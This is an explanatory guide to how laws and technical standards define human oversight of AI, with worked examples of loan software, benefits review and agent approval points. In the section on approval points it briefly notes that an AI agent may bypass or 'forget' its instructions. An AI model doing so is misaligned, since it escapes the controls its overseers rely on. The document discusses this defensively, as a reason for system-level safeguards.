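# Technical standards that require human oversight of AI: how countries write them with industry

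## What technical standards are and what human oversight means

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means the arrangements that let people understand, monitor, correct or stop an AI system. Laws that require it usually do so in a phrase or two. The detailed instructions that a software supplier can build to and an inspector can check are often in a technical standard, a document that experts, many of them from industry, negotiate in the committees of a recognised standards body.

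Suppose a benefits office in Britain uses software to work out who is entitled to a payment. The managers do not want the software to turn people away by itself, so they tell a caseworker to review every refusal. Dozens of times a day, the caseworker opens a file, sees the software's recommendation and clicks "confirm". It is unclear whether this counts as reviewing the refusals.

Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The article does not define "meaningful", but Article 22D lets a minister decide by regulation whether particular cases qualify. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's local authorities, traces the idea of meaningful involvement to earlier guidelines in which European data protection regulators asked for more than a token gesture.

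Britain's regulator, the ICO, has drafted a fuller answer. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM is automated decision-making), the reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
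- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

Spot checks are not enough, because the decisions nobody checks have had no human involvement. The review also has to come before the office applies the decision to the claimant. The caseworker who just clicks probably fails this test. But the test is provisional, because the ICO put the text out for consultation and promised in *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) that a statutory code would follow. In mid-November 2026 the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

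Elsewhere, legislators have tried to define human oversight themselves. The version of a New York bill on the State Senate's website defines "meaningful human review" as review by people who understand the system's risks and shortcomings, are trained to use it and have authority to alter the decision. The governor signed the bill into law and, according to Byteback's *New York LOADinG Act amended*, signed amendments to it within weeks, so the early wording may not match the current law.

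A minister, a regulator or a legislature can therefore decide what "review" means. So can a standards committee.

### Standards and technical regulations

A standard is usually defined as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. This definition, which appears in NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024), comes from a vocabulary shared by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). A standard does not by itself oblige anyone to follow it.

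Unlike a standard, a technical regulation is defined in the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* as a document "with which compliance is mandatory". It lays down product characteristics or the related production methods. A law requiring all batteries to be rechargeable would be an example.

A document's title does not reliably show whether it is a standard or a technical regulation. The American federal "standard" for children's car seats runs to more than 18,000 words and even specifies the temperature at which testers wash the dummies' clothes, a detail highlighted in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023). Because car-seat makers must comply with it, it is a technical regulation for trade purposes.

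Many familiar standards exist so that different companies' products work together, such as plugs and sockets. NIST, the US government's standards agency, observes that AI systems mostly work without that kind of agreement. AI standards have tended to set vocabulary, management duties and ways of measuring, and many of them cover how people and machines interact, which is harder to standardize. In 2024 NIST sorted possible topics by readiness and put the design of human-AI interaction for effective decision-making in the least ready group, where a standard was needed but the foundational research was still missing. Committees have nevertheless gone ahead with standards on human oversight.

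### How a voluntary standard gains force

One way is for a law to refer to the standard. The US workplace safety regulator often does this with standards from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private body, and often updates its rules when new versions appear. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, points out that the law can either require everyone to follow the standard or treat it as one sufficient way of complying and allow others. Either way, the duty comes from the law. A reference to a standard can explain how to meet a legal requirement but cannot extend that requirement, according to *AI governance and standards* (2025), a policy paper from the International Chamber of Commerce.

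Public buyers can require a standard through their contracts. The benefits office could state in its tender that suppliers must hold a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on how an organisation manages its AI. The law would not require a software company to get the certificate, but a company without one would lose the sale. The ICC urges governments to buy this way instead of writing their own requirements, partly because tender conditions reach small firms that never follow standards work.

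The European Union links technical standards to law through a "presumption of conformity". The European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write a standard in support of a particular law. The Commission assesses the result and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard. The JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* explains that a provider (the organisation that supplies an AI system) that follows such a standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement, which for human oversight is Article 14 of the EU AI Act. A provider may still prove compliance another way, but it must then make the whole argument to the authorities without the help of the standard, so a "voluntary" standard might feel compulsory to a small company.

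A standard brings the presumption of conformity only once the Official Journal has cited it; publication by a standards body is not enough. Serbia's standards body, ISS (2026), warns in its online catalogue that a standard has not been cited unless the word "harmonized" appears beside the EU law in question. The presumption also does not give a company immunity. The Ada Lovelace Institute gives the example of a company that follows every relevant standard and still has to answer for a product that turns out to discriminate.

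Until the harmonised standards are cited, providers have only the text of the law and whatever help the authorities offer. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, published its *Human oversight guideline* (2025) to provide practical recommendations in the meantime.

### Who writes the standards and who checks them

Two committees matter most here. SC 42, a joint committee of ISO and IEC, writes international AI standards. JTC 21, a joint committee of the European bodies CEN and CENELEC, writes European ones. Its remit includes supporting EU legislation and considering whether to adopt SC 42's work. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, reports that as of July 2026 SC 42 had published 44 documents and was developing 48, while JTC 21 had published 18 and was developing 35.

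Each committee has drafted a text on human oversight. SC 42 drafted ISO/IEC 42105, which went to national bodies as ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025). JTC 21 drafted prEN 18229-3 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). Germany's DIN published it for comment as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), with comments due by 7 October 2026.

National standards bodies, such as BSI in Britain, DIN in Germany, ANSI in the United States and BIS in India, publish national standards and represent their countries in ISO. Their ties to government vary. Standards work in the United States is mostly private, and NIST stresses that federal agencies are one participant among many. In many other countries, the government plays a larger role.

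Inside the national body, a mirror committee follows each international committee and decides the country's comments and votes. In the Indian body, BIS, the mirror committee for SC 42 is LITD 30, which gives India's opinion on drafts. In Germany, DIN's catalogue lists a single group on trustworthiness as the national committee responsible for both the European and the ISO/IEC drafts on oversight. Luxembourg also has one national committee, with 28 delegates, for both SC 42 and JTC 21. As a result, the same people often debate the international wording and then, a few months later, the European wording.

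Once an ISO/IEC standard is approved, each national body can choose whether to publish it as its own. Members of CEN and CENELEC have less freedom because internal rules govern how they must give a European standard national status, as noted on the cover of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), another JTC 21 draft. These members include bodies from outside the EU, such as BSI.

Checking whether anyone follows a standard is called conformity assessment. The maker or an outside body can do it, but the committee that wrote the standard does not. The outside body is usually a certifier, a company whose auditors visit an organisation, compare its practice with the standard and issue a certificate if the two match. An accreditor, in most countries a single national organisation, checks that certifiers are competent. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets the requirements for certifiers that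 audit AI management systems. A certificate for an AI management system covers how an organisation runs its AI work, not whether a caseworker reviewed a particular claim properly.

### "Shall" and "should"

In ISO, IEC and European standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. If a standard contained the sentence "The provider shall give the reviewer a means of overriding the output," a provider whose software had no override could not claim to conform. If the sentence used "should" instead, the provider could still claim to conform without adding an override.

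The choice of verb also has legal weight in Europe. According to the JRC, the European Commission's research service, a document made up only of guidance and recommendations cannot give presumption of conformity. ISO/IEC 42105 is titled as guidance, so it could not give that presumption under the AI Act. The scope of the European draft, as printed in *AI trustworthiness framework* by BSI, Britain's standards body, covers "requirements, and guidance", and the draft's introduction has a clause on verbal forms.

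Even a standard full of "shall" requirements will not specify exactly what the caseworker at the benefits office must do. The JRC doubts that any standard can prescribe oversight measures for every AI system in advance. It expects the European standard to set requirements for how a provider selects measures, builds them in and tests whether they work. The provider would then largely decide what "review" means, within limits set by the committee.

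### Forms of human oversight

ISO/IEC 42105 uses the term "human oversight" for "human control and monitoring of AI systems". This covers arrangements that differ considerably in what a person has to do and, most of all, in when the person acts.

In human-in-the-loop oversight, a person must approve or make each decision before it takes effect. The ICO gives the example of an employer whose clocking-in system flags a worker for repeated lateness. A human resources manager then looks at the data and decides whether to issue a warning.

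In human-on-the-loop oversight, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. For example, a bank's software might freeze accounts as soon as it suspects fraud, while an analyst follows the freezes on a screen and can lift any of them or switch the software off. The bank can act quickly when money is leaving an account, but a customer whose account is wrongly frozen loses access to it until the analyst notices the mistake.

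In after-the-fact review, a person examines a decision once it has taken effect, either in response to a complaint or as a routine check. In another of the ICO's examples, a bank's system decides in real time whether to offer a customer a higher credit limit, and an employee looks at the case only if the customer challenges the result.

The ICO wants human involvement before a decision applies, so only the human resources manager's review takes a decision out of the British rules on solely automated decisions. The fraud analyst and the complaints handler review decisions too late to do so. Later review can still serve as a safeguard under Article 22C of the same law, which requires that people subject to a significant automated decision be able to obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

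Standards writers sometimes divide oversight differently. The table of contents that DIN published for the European draft lists three categories of measure: retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. Retrospective review is the same as after-the-fact review, and continuous monitoring is a form of human-on-the-loop oversight. Alert-triggered intervention could be either human-in-the-loop or human-on-the-loop, depending on whether the system waits for an answer after it raises the alarm.

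Policy documents often use "human-in-the-loop" more loosely, for oversight of any kind. This can do a lot of harm in a requirement. For example, a rule that every fraud tool must have "a human in the loop" would, read literally, stop a bank from freezing an account until an employee approved it. Whoever drafts the standard therefore has to find out which arrangement the policymakers wanted. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that organisations already put meaningful human involvement into practice inconsistently.

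### Three positions on who should decide

Some, including the ICC, want countries to adopt international standards, without changes wherever possible, so that a company can meet one set of requirements in every market. Others want national or regional standards where the international ones fall short. Their main argument, made by the JRC, is that existing international work tends to protect the objectives of organisations using AI, whereas the law is concerned with harm to individuals. A third group wants legislatures, regulators and courts to decide what adequate oversight is because, like the Ada Lovelace Institute, they doubt that industry-led committees have the understanding or the legitimacy to make value judgements for everyone else.

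## Deciding which AI systems and actions need a human overseer

A policy that asks for human oversight "where relevant" leaves each company to decide where that is. Someone has to replace the phrase with a trigger, which is a fact about an AI system or an action it is about to take that an outsider can check. If the fact holds, oversight is required. EU law already defines the trigger, so the standards committee only has to specify what happens once it is met. In a country without such a law, the committee has to define the trigger in the standard itself.

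Regulators tend to start from the principle that oversight should be proportionate to risk. The EDPS (2026), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, calls for formal, fail-safe oversight where people's rights are at high risk and accepts lighter arrangements elsewhere. But two engineers could honestly disagree about whether a particular tool is high-risk, and an inspector could not prove either wrong. Rule-writers have tried to settle such disagreements by listing uses, grading systems by likely impact, or naming actions that need a person's consent.

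Loan-screening software is a good test case because credit appears in most of the lists. Suppose the software reads an application, predicts whether the applicant will repay, and accepts or refuses. Its answer can go straight to the applicant, or to a loan officer who then makes the decision. The rules differ most over the set-up with the loan officer.

### Lists of uses

The European Commission's web page on the law, *AI Act*, sets out four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, such as social scoring, and the lowest covers systems that pose minimal or no risk. Article 14 requires human oversight of systems at the high-risk level, and a system can be classed as high-risk in two ways.

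An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain products regulated by product safety law, or if it is such a product itself. The software in a surgical robot is one example. A system can also be high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers sensitive uses such as scoring exams, sorting CVs, identifying people remotely by their faces, and credit scoring that could deny someone a loan. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the rules for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027 and those for AI in products from 2 August 2028, both later than first planned.

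The loan software is high-risk in both set-ups because the list is based on what a system is for. The Act as adopted in 2024 exempts Annex III systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but the exemption never covers a system that profiles people. Predicting whether a particular person will repay is profiling, so a lender cannot avoid the high-risk category by adding an officer at the end of the process. The provider must build software that people can oversee, which may mean human-in-the-loop or human-on-the-loop oversight, but the officer does not have to approve every loan.

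South Korea's AI Framework Act, in force since 22 January 2026, looks similar as written. The law firm Bae, Kim & Lee's *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025) describes a two-step test for "high-impact" AI. The system must work in a listed area and be likely to significantly affect life, physical safety or fundamental rights. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, which covers changes to the enforcement decree up to July 2026, includes loan assessments among the listed areas. Businesses classify their own systems and can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm the result. If a system is high-impact, Article 34 requires them to assign people to manage and oversee it.

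According to Park's *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (2026), the ministry then narrowed the category without amending the statute, through a guideline published on the day the law took effect. For hiring, the guideline covers only full automation. For lending, it covers certain types of loan review that AI significantly affects. It largely excludes uses with a human in the loop. The ministry noted that few current uses qualify apart from highly automated self-driving cars, and that the rules are aimed at future risks. Those cars are exempt from some or all of the duties if they comply with their own sector's law. Park, a law professor in Seoul, has long campaigned for a different kind of law, but these details come from the ministry's own documents. The ministry adopted a revised guideline a week later (Digital Policy Alert, *Ministry of Science and ICT released revised high-impact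 AI decision guidelines*, 2026), so the wording on loans may have changed.

The guideline also changed who owes the duty to whom. Park gives a hiring example that also applies to lending. The ministry treats a bank that buys loan software as a "user", the party the law protects. The supplier owes the bank a properly overseen system, but the same provisions give the bank no duty to the loan applicant.

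In the United States, the federal rule for when AI needs human oversight covers only the government's own use of AI. The White House budget office (OMB) set this rule in memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025. ML Strategies (2025) reports that the memorandum replaced several tiers with a single "high-impact" category. In a comparison, the Federation of American Scientists explains that the earlier rules labeled "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" systems separately, and warns of uneven protection across federal agencies.

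*Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, a law-firm summary, reproduces the memorandum's definition of high-impact AI as AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision with legal, material, binding or significant effect in one of six areas. One area includes access to credit, so the memorandum covers a federal agency that lends to small firms. It does not cover private banks. According to the National Law Review, agencies must test a high-impact system before deployment, assess its impact, ensure human oversight and offer remedies or appeals.

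Much depends on the words "principal basis". OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, guidance from the US government's personnel agency, says AI output is generally not a principal basis if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and adopts the result. OPM adds that human oversight alone does not exempt a use; the official's review has to supply its own justification for the decision. OPM was writing about hiring, where the memorandum also presumes some uses to be high-impact. If the same reasoning held for lending, the software would fall outside the category when an officer worked through the applicant's accounts, but not when the officer only clicked "confirm".

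Under both the Korean and American triggers, whether an organisation must provide human oversight depends partly on whether a human is already involved. This makes some sense, since an officer who really decides is the safeguard the rule was meant to secure. But the organisation has to judge whether its reviewers really decide before any of the oversight requirements apply to it, and it may judge this badly.

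British evidence suggests that organisations do misjudge whether their tools only support decisions. The UK rules on solely automated decisions have a similar trigger, and the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most employers thought their automated recruitment tools only supported decisions. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, the regulator spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many of those automating recruitment were likely relying on solely automated decisions. The sample was small and the findings did not cover lending, but a lender has the same incentive to classify a tool as support, because doing so saves it work.

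### Graded impact levels

Canada's federal government grades each system instead of asking only whether it belongs to a category. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department must complete an impact assessment and publish the result before it puts a system into use. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* converts the answers to a questionnaire into a percentage score, and the score falls into one of four ranges. The questions cover effects on rights, health, economic interests and ecosystems, as well as how long a decision lasts and whether anyone can reverse it. The levels in the directive's 2023 text work like this:

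| Level | Likely impact | How lasting | Who may make the final decision | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Reversible and brief | The software alone | No special approval |
| II | Moderate | Likely reversible, short-term | The software alone | No special approval |
| III | High | Difficult to reverse, ongoing | A person | The department's deputy head |
| IV | Very high | Irreversible, perpetual | A person | The Treasury Board |

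At Levels III and IV, the process must also include specific points at which a person intervenes before the final decision. Training requirements also increase with the level. Level II requires only documentation, Level III adds courses, and Level IV adds repeat courses and a check that staff have completed them. The government amended the directive in June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* describes the main improvements as greater transparency, stronger accountability for senior officials, better testing and monitoring, and more consistency with other policies, none of which changes who makes the final decision.

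Suppose a federal agency uses the loan software for small, short-term loans. If the score is Level II, the software may refuse applicants by itself. If the agency uses it for loans that keep family farms in business, the score might reach Level III, and then an official must make each decision. An EU-style list would treat both programmes alike.

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that the directive covers systems that assist an official, including those where the official makes the final decision. The agency must still assess the software, publish the result and meet the requirements for the system's impact level.

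A few percentage points in the score can determine whether a system may decide alone, and the department that wants to automate answers the questionnaire itself. Publishing the assessment makes overly generous answers easier to spot, and from Level II the department must also get an expert review or publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. The directive applies only to federal institutions, so it does not bind a private Canadian bank.

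### Approval points for AI agents

Lists and levels both classify a whole system or use. This works less well for an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out many steps by itself. A loan agent might fetch bank statements, query a credit bureau, ask the applicant for a missing payslip, calculate an offer, send the contract and release the money. There would be little point in having the agent if an officer had to approve every step, but an officer who approved only its deployment would not catch a payment to the wrong account. The rule therefore has to specify which actions need a person's approval.

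Singapore has published the most detailed attempt among the countries compared here. Its minister for digital development launched the framework in January 2026 as guidance for organisations, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The current version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), comes from the country's infocomm regulator and recommends human approval for four kinds of action:

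- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, making final decisions in fields like healthcare or law, or doing anything that may create liability;
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments;
- atypical behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's scope of work;
- actions that the user has chosen to control, such as purchases above a set amount.

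The loan agent would not need approval to read a bank statement, but it would need approval to release the money, because that is a payment. It would also need approval to send the contract, because a contract creates further obligations, which IMDA notes make a change hard to reverse.

A refusal is harder to classify, because the lender can reverse it next week but the applicant may have lost the house by then. An engineer who thought mainly about reversibility would require approval for payouts, which protects the lender, but not for refusals. Refusals would need an officer's approval only if the lender classed them as high-stakes or counted the refusal letter as a message that needs approval, and the framework leaves those judgements to the organisation. In a cautious example from the framework's case studies, agents at Bank of Singapore draft a memo on the source of a customer's wealth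 but make no credit decisions, and staff validate and approve the memo.

Dayos, which sells business automation, set approval points systematically. It scored each type of internal IT request on how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review the request. An AI agent handles 60% of requests alone, such as password resets. For another 30%, such as repairs to failed connections between programs, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. The agent does not touch the remaining 10%, which includes security changes. The question about realistic review is a useful addition because everyone assumes that somebody is checking at an approval point, so one that no one has time to staff is worse than none.

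Approval requirements can also depend on what happens while the system is running, unlike a category fixed when the organisation bought the software. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, reads files freely but needs permission to edit them, and that permission expires at the end of the session. If a command resembles one the user has already approved but looks riskier, the agent's protections can require new approval.

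An advantage of approval points for a standards committee is that an inspector can test them, for example by telling the agent to make a payment without consent and checking whether the payment goes through. The test is most meaningful if the block is built into the payment system. IMDA advises against relying on written instructions to the agent where a system-level control is possible, since an agent may bypass or "forget" its instructions. It also suggests that the system refuse an action by default if the human approver cannot be reached.

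### The loan software under each rule

The table applies each trigger to the two set-ups. The Korean and American entries for the officer's review are inferences from guidance that does not settle the question for loans.

| Rule | Whose lending it reaches | Software decides alone | Officer reviews independently and decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU list | Public and private lenders to individuals | High-risk | High-risk |
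| Korean list | Suppliers of loan software, not the banks that use it | Probably high-impact | Probably not high-impact |
| US federal list | Federal agencies | High-impact | Probably not high-impact |
| Canadian levels | Federal institutions | Allowed at Levels I and II only | Allowed, and still subject to the directive |
| Singaporean approval points | Any organisation, as guidance | Approval advised for payments, contracts and high-stakes refusals | The officer's decision is an approval point; the payment may need another |

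The rules for fully automated lending are fairly similar across jurisdictions. But when a loan officer is involved, the same product is high-risk in the EU and may carry no oversight duty in Korea. A lender whose officer only clicks "confirm" might wrongly believe it belongs in the last column.

### Triggers that are too wide or too narrow

Suppose the lender receives 1,000 applications a day and has four loan officers, each working eight hours. If the trigger sends every application to an officer, the officers have less than two minutes for each, which is only enough time to read the software's recommendation and agree with it. If the trigger sends only the 150 borderline cases, they have almost 13 minutes for each and can open the payslips.

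IMDA warns of the first outcome. It considers continuous human oversight of every agent workflow impractical at scale and expects constant approval requests to cause alert fatigue and automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A later section covers experiments on how often routine approval lets errors through.

With the narrower trigger, 850 applicants get an answer that no officer has seen. If the software is confidently wrong about a group, such as people who recently moved from abroad, their cases won't count as borderline and no officer will see them. Dayos deals with a similar gap by having a reviewer audit a cross-section of the automated requests every two weeks. The lender could audit 50 randomly chosen automated decisions a day and still leave officers more than nine minutes per case. Reversing a wrong refusal helps only if the applicant can still use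 the loan, so audits suit small loans better than mortgages.

Korea's draft decree drew complaints about both errors. *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2025) records that civil society groups called the regulation "virtually non-existent", while industry argued that it would hinder competitiveness. Later on, complaints that a trigger is too wide are more likely to be heard than complaints that it is too narrow. Companies will object to the extra wages and delays, but an applicant refused under a trigger that is too narrow may never learn that software was involved.

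This is a reason to keep the scope wide and vary the duties within it. A system would be covered because of how its decisions affect people, whether or not an employee gives final approval, and its likely impact would determine how much oversight it needs. Canada's directive comes closest to this approach. Including a harmless tool would then mean only filling in a questionnaire, whereas a harmful tool left out may go unnoticed for years.

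Park objects that general AI laws duplicate what banking or medical regulators already require. He also argues that the form of oversight should depend on the kind of harm. He favours human-in-the-loop oversight for decisions about people's rights, such as loans, carried out by the organisation that makes the decision. For safety systems, he favours human-on-the-loop oversight, with the developer able to act in an emergency. AI systems for power grids and mortgages might both score at the highest level, but requiring an engineer to approve every switching operation would make the grid less safe.

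## What a human oversight standard requires, clause by clause

When a system needs human oversight, the overseers must be able to do certain things, and somebody has to give them the tools, training and time to do them. In the EU, the legal starting point is Article 14 of the AI Act, which is about a page long. The European standard now in draft is meant to turn that page into requirements an inspector can check.

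### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The article, which AESIA reprints in full in its guideline, begins by telling providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. The people assigned to oversight must be able to:

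- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or stop it so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

The provider must enable all of this "as appropriate and proportionate", but nobody has to use these abilities. A system might still comply even if a caseworker who could override any refusal has not done so in three years. Only the word "effectively" implies more than having the ability, and the article does not say how to measure it.

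AESIA's guide quotes the Act's 2024 wording. AESIA plans to update the guide for a regulation amending the Act. The European Parliament adopted its position on that regulation on 16 June 2026 (Council of the EU, 2026).

Under Article 14, a provider may use either or both of two kinds of oversight measures. It builds one kind into the system, where technically feasible, and identifies the other for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to carry out.

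*Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), from the German electrical engineering association VDE, presents these duties alongside those of deployers under Article 26. A deployer must choose overseers with the competence, training and authority for the job. It must also follow the provider's instructions for use, check that the input data suit the purpose, and suspend the system if risks or malfunctions appear.

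For the benefits office, this means the supplier builds the override button and explains when to use it, while the office trains the caseworkers and gives them time to read the files. If the caseworkers still click through 300 files a day, each organisation can blame the other, because the supplier provided a button and the office followed the instructions, which didn't include how long a review takes.

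Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that searches a crowd for faces in a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. If a stadium could lawfully use such a system to find banned supporters, a steward could not turn someone away based on the match alone, or after only one colleague had confirmed it. The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, where these systems have their most obvious uses, if the rule is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

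### The European draft

Human oversight got its own European draft only in 2026. JTC 21 had combined it with logging and transparency in a single document, prEN 18229-1, which ISS still lists under the old description. In March 2026 ISS registered a new Part 3 on transparency and human oversight. By the end of May, when DIN opened its own project, Part 3 covered human oversight alone. Guides written before the split, including those from AESIA and VDE, refer readers to prEN 18229-1, which no longer covers human oversight.

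The split also means an inspector may need two documents to answer one question. An inspector checking whether anyone really looked at a biometric match would need a record of who reviewed it. The clause on logging "natural persons involved in review" is in the May 2026 draft of Part 1, which now covers only logging.

JTC 21's drafts are confidential while they are being written, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Part 3 became available for public comment in the summer of 2026. DIN sells the text from 105.20 euros, and BSI offered it for reading and comment on its website. DIN's free contents list gives each clause's title and page number but not its wording, so readers who rely on it can only infer what a clause demands from its title, Article 14 and the committee's other drafts. The wording may change in response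 to the public comments.

Clause 5, the main part of the draft, runs from page 13 to page 26. It covers risk, then types of oversight, the functions an overseer needs, and finally biometric systems.

### Risk scenarios and reaction time

The first operative clauses are titled "Identification of risk scenarios" and "Reaction timeframe". This order makes sense because nobody can tell whether a person can prevent a harm without knowing what it is and how quickly it would happen.

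Suppose AI software controls the pressure in a local gas network, and a faulty sensor leads it to open a valve too far. The alert takes 5 seconds to reach the operator's screen. The operator needs 20 seconds to understand the problem and 10 seconds to close the valve remotely:

5 + 20 + 10 = 35 seconds

The operator has 25 seconds to spare if the pipe reaches its safe limit after 60 seconds, but is still working out what the alert means if the pipe reaches it after 15 seconds.

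Better training would not help in the second case, because even an operator who understood the alert instantly would need 15 seconds (5 for the alert and 10 for the action), which leaves no margin. The provider has to design the system to switch to a safe state automatically, for example by closing the valve to a preset position. The operator can then investigate and decide when to restart.

The draft has a clause titled "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention", which probably addresses cases like this. The clause will need tight wording, because a provider that could declare human intervention infeasible without showing its calculations might use the clause to avoid building a decent alarm. The automatic response also has a drawback, since a false alarm could leave a few streets without heating.

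The next title is "Overload and conflict". An operator with enough time to handle one fault may not have enough for two. Suppose two valves fail at once in the version where the pipe reaches its limit after 60 seconds. The operator deals with the first by second 35 and needs another 30 seconds for the second, and so finishes at second 65, five seconds too late. The title does not define "conflict", which could mean two overseers giving opposite instructions or one overseer with competing duties.

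### Workload

Overload can also build up slowly, without any alarm. Suppose a large benefits office has 2,000 proposed refusals a day, and a proper review takes 4 minutes. After breaks, meetings and other work, each reviewer has 360 usable minutes:

2,000 × 4 ÷ 360 = 22.2, so the office needs 23 reviewers

With 22 reviewers, the office would fall behind by 20 cases a day. With ten, reviewers would have 1 minute and 48 seconds per case and would have to skip part of the review. The calculation also leaves out absences, so the office must employ 26 reviewers to have 23 at work when one in ten is absent.

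The result depends heavily on the 4 minutes, so the office has to measure that figure properly. A sound method would be to give reviewers files containing known mistakes and time how long they take to find them. If that took 6 minutes, the office would need 34 reviewers. An office that instead timed caseworkers who were already just clicking "confirm" might conclude that a review takes 20 seconds and that it has far too many staff.

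The draft's contents list has no clause on staffing. This is unsurprising, because the draft is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market, and these suppliers do not hire their customers' caseworkers. A supplier could still tell customers how long a review takes and design the software so that unreviewed cases wait in a queue instead of going through automatically.

The last risk clause is "Review of oversight assignments". An assignment that worked at launch can stop working when the number of cases doubles or the experienced reviewers leave.

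### Categories of oversight measure

The draft has separate clauses for continuous monitoring, alert-triggered intervention and retrospective review. A provider might combine all three. In the gas network, for example, an operator watches the pressure during the day, an alert wakes someone at night, and an engineer reviews the week's valve movements on Friday.

Retrospective review is good at finding patterns but does little to protect the person whose case went wrong. Suppose 1% of the office's automated decisions are wrong, and a reviewer who never misses an error checks 50 chosen at random each day. The reviewer would have only about a 39% chance of finding an error on a given day. Over five days, with 250 cases checked, the chance rises to about 92%, but by then many other claimants have received wrong decisions that nobody checked.

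An alert can direct attention to the right case sooner, but only if the system detects that something is unusual. Continuous monitoring does not depend on an alert, but somebody must keep paying attention through long periods when nothing happens.

None of the three titles plainly describes prior approval of every decision, the arrangement most people have in mind when they ask for a human in the loop. Earlier EU policy did include it. Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, describe the European Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI, which gave four examples of oversight. A person could:

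- approve an output before it took effect;
- review it afterwards;
- monitor the system and intervene in real time;
- rely on limits built into the design, at which the system would hand the decision over.

The new draft may include prior approval under one of the three categories. If it does not, a country that wants a person to approve each refusal of benefits will have to write that requirement elsewhere.

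The draft then turns to measures that the deployer carries out. One clause, titled "Limitations on residual risk", concerns the risk that remains after other protections are in place. Article 14 lets a provider rely on deployer measures alone, so it could in principle sell a risky product and tell the customer to watch it carefully. The clause seems intended to limit how much risk a provider can pass on this way. Another clause covers notifications that the deployer sets up. It would matter if, for example, the benefits office sent the supplier's alerts to its own case-management system and nobody there read them.

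### Automation bias and understanding the output

On automation bias, Article 14 requires only that overseers can remain aware of it. The draft has a clause on awareness and another on testing. The testing clause could add a great deal, because a supplier can meet an awareness requirement with a slide in a training course, and a test might show that reviewers who have seen the slide still accept wrong recommendations. A later section describes experiments on this problem.

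However, both clauses fit on part of page 21, so the committee can hardly have specified how many people to test, which cases to test them on, or what result counts as a failure. It is also unclear from the title who has to be tested. A supplier can recruit volunteers before it sells the product, but they will be less tired than a caseworker at the end of a long afternoon.

AESIA suggests a "forced error mode" in which the system deliberately produces wrong outputs to test the judgement of the people using it. In the benefits office, the software might recommend refusing a fictional claimant who plainly qualifies. The office would then count how many caseworkers noticed the error. The fictional cases would have to stay out of the payment system, and the test would work best if caseworkers did not know which cases were fictional.

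Two further clauses cover training material for overseers and help with interpreting outputs. AESIA's example of a system that grants social aid shows what such help might include. Staff would see in plain language how accurate the predictions have been, whether families in similar situations receive similar results, and whether the decisions follow the aid policy. Technicians would get the same information in technical form. Applicants would learn why the system refused them and what would have to be different for it to approve them.

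That last kind of explanation also helps the reviewer. A caseworker who reads "Refused: risk score 0.81" has nothing to check, but one who reads "Refused because recorded income exceeds the limit by 40 euros a month" can check the recorded income against the payslip.

### Disregard, override, reverse and safe state

The draft has a separate clause for each of the overseer's main functions. Article 14 does not define the verbs, so the examples here use their ordinary meanings and apply them to the benefits software.

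| Function | What the user does | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Disregard | Decides the claim without using the recommendation | Complete a claim with the recommendation hidden |
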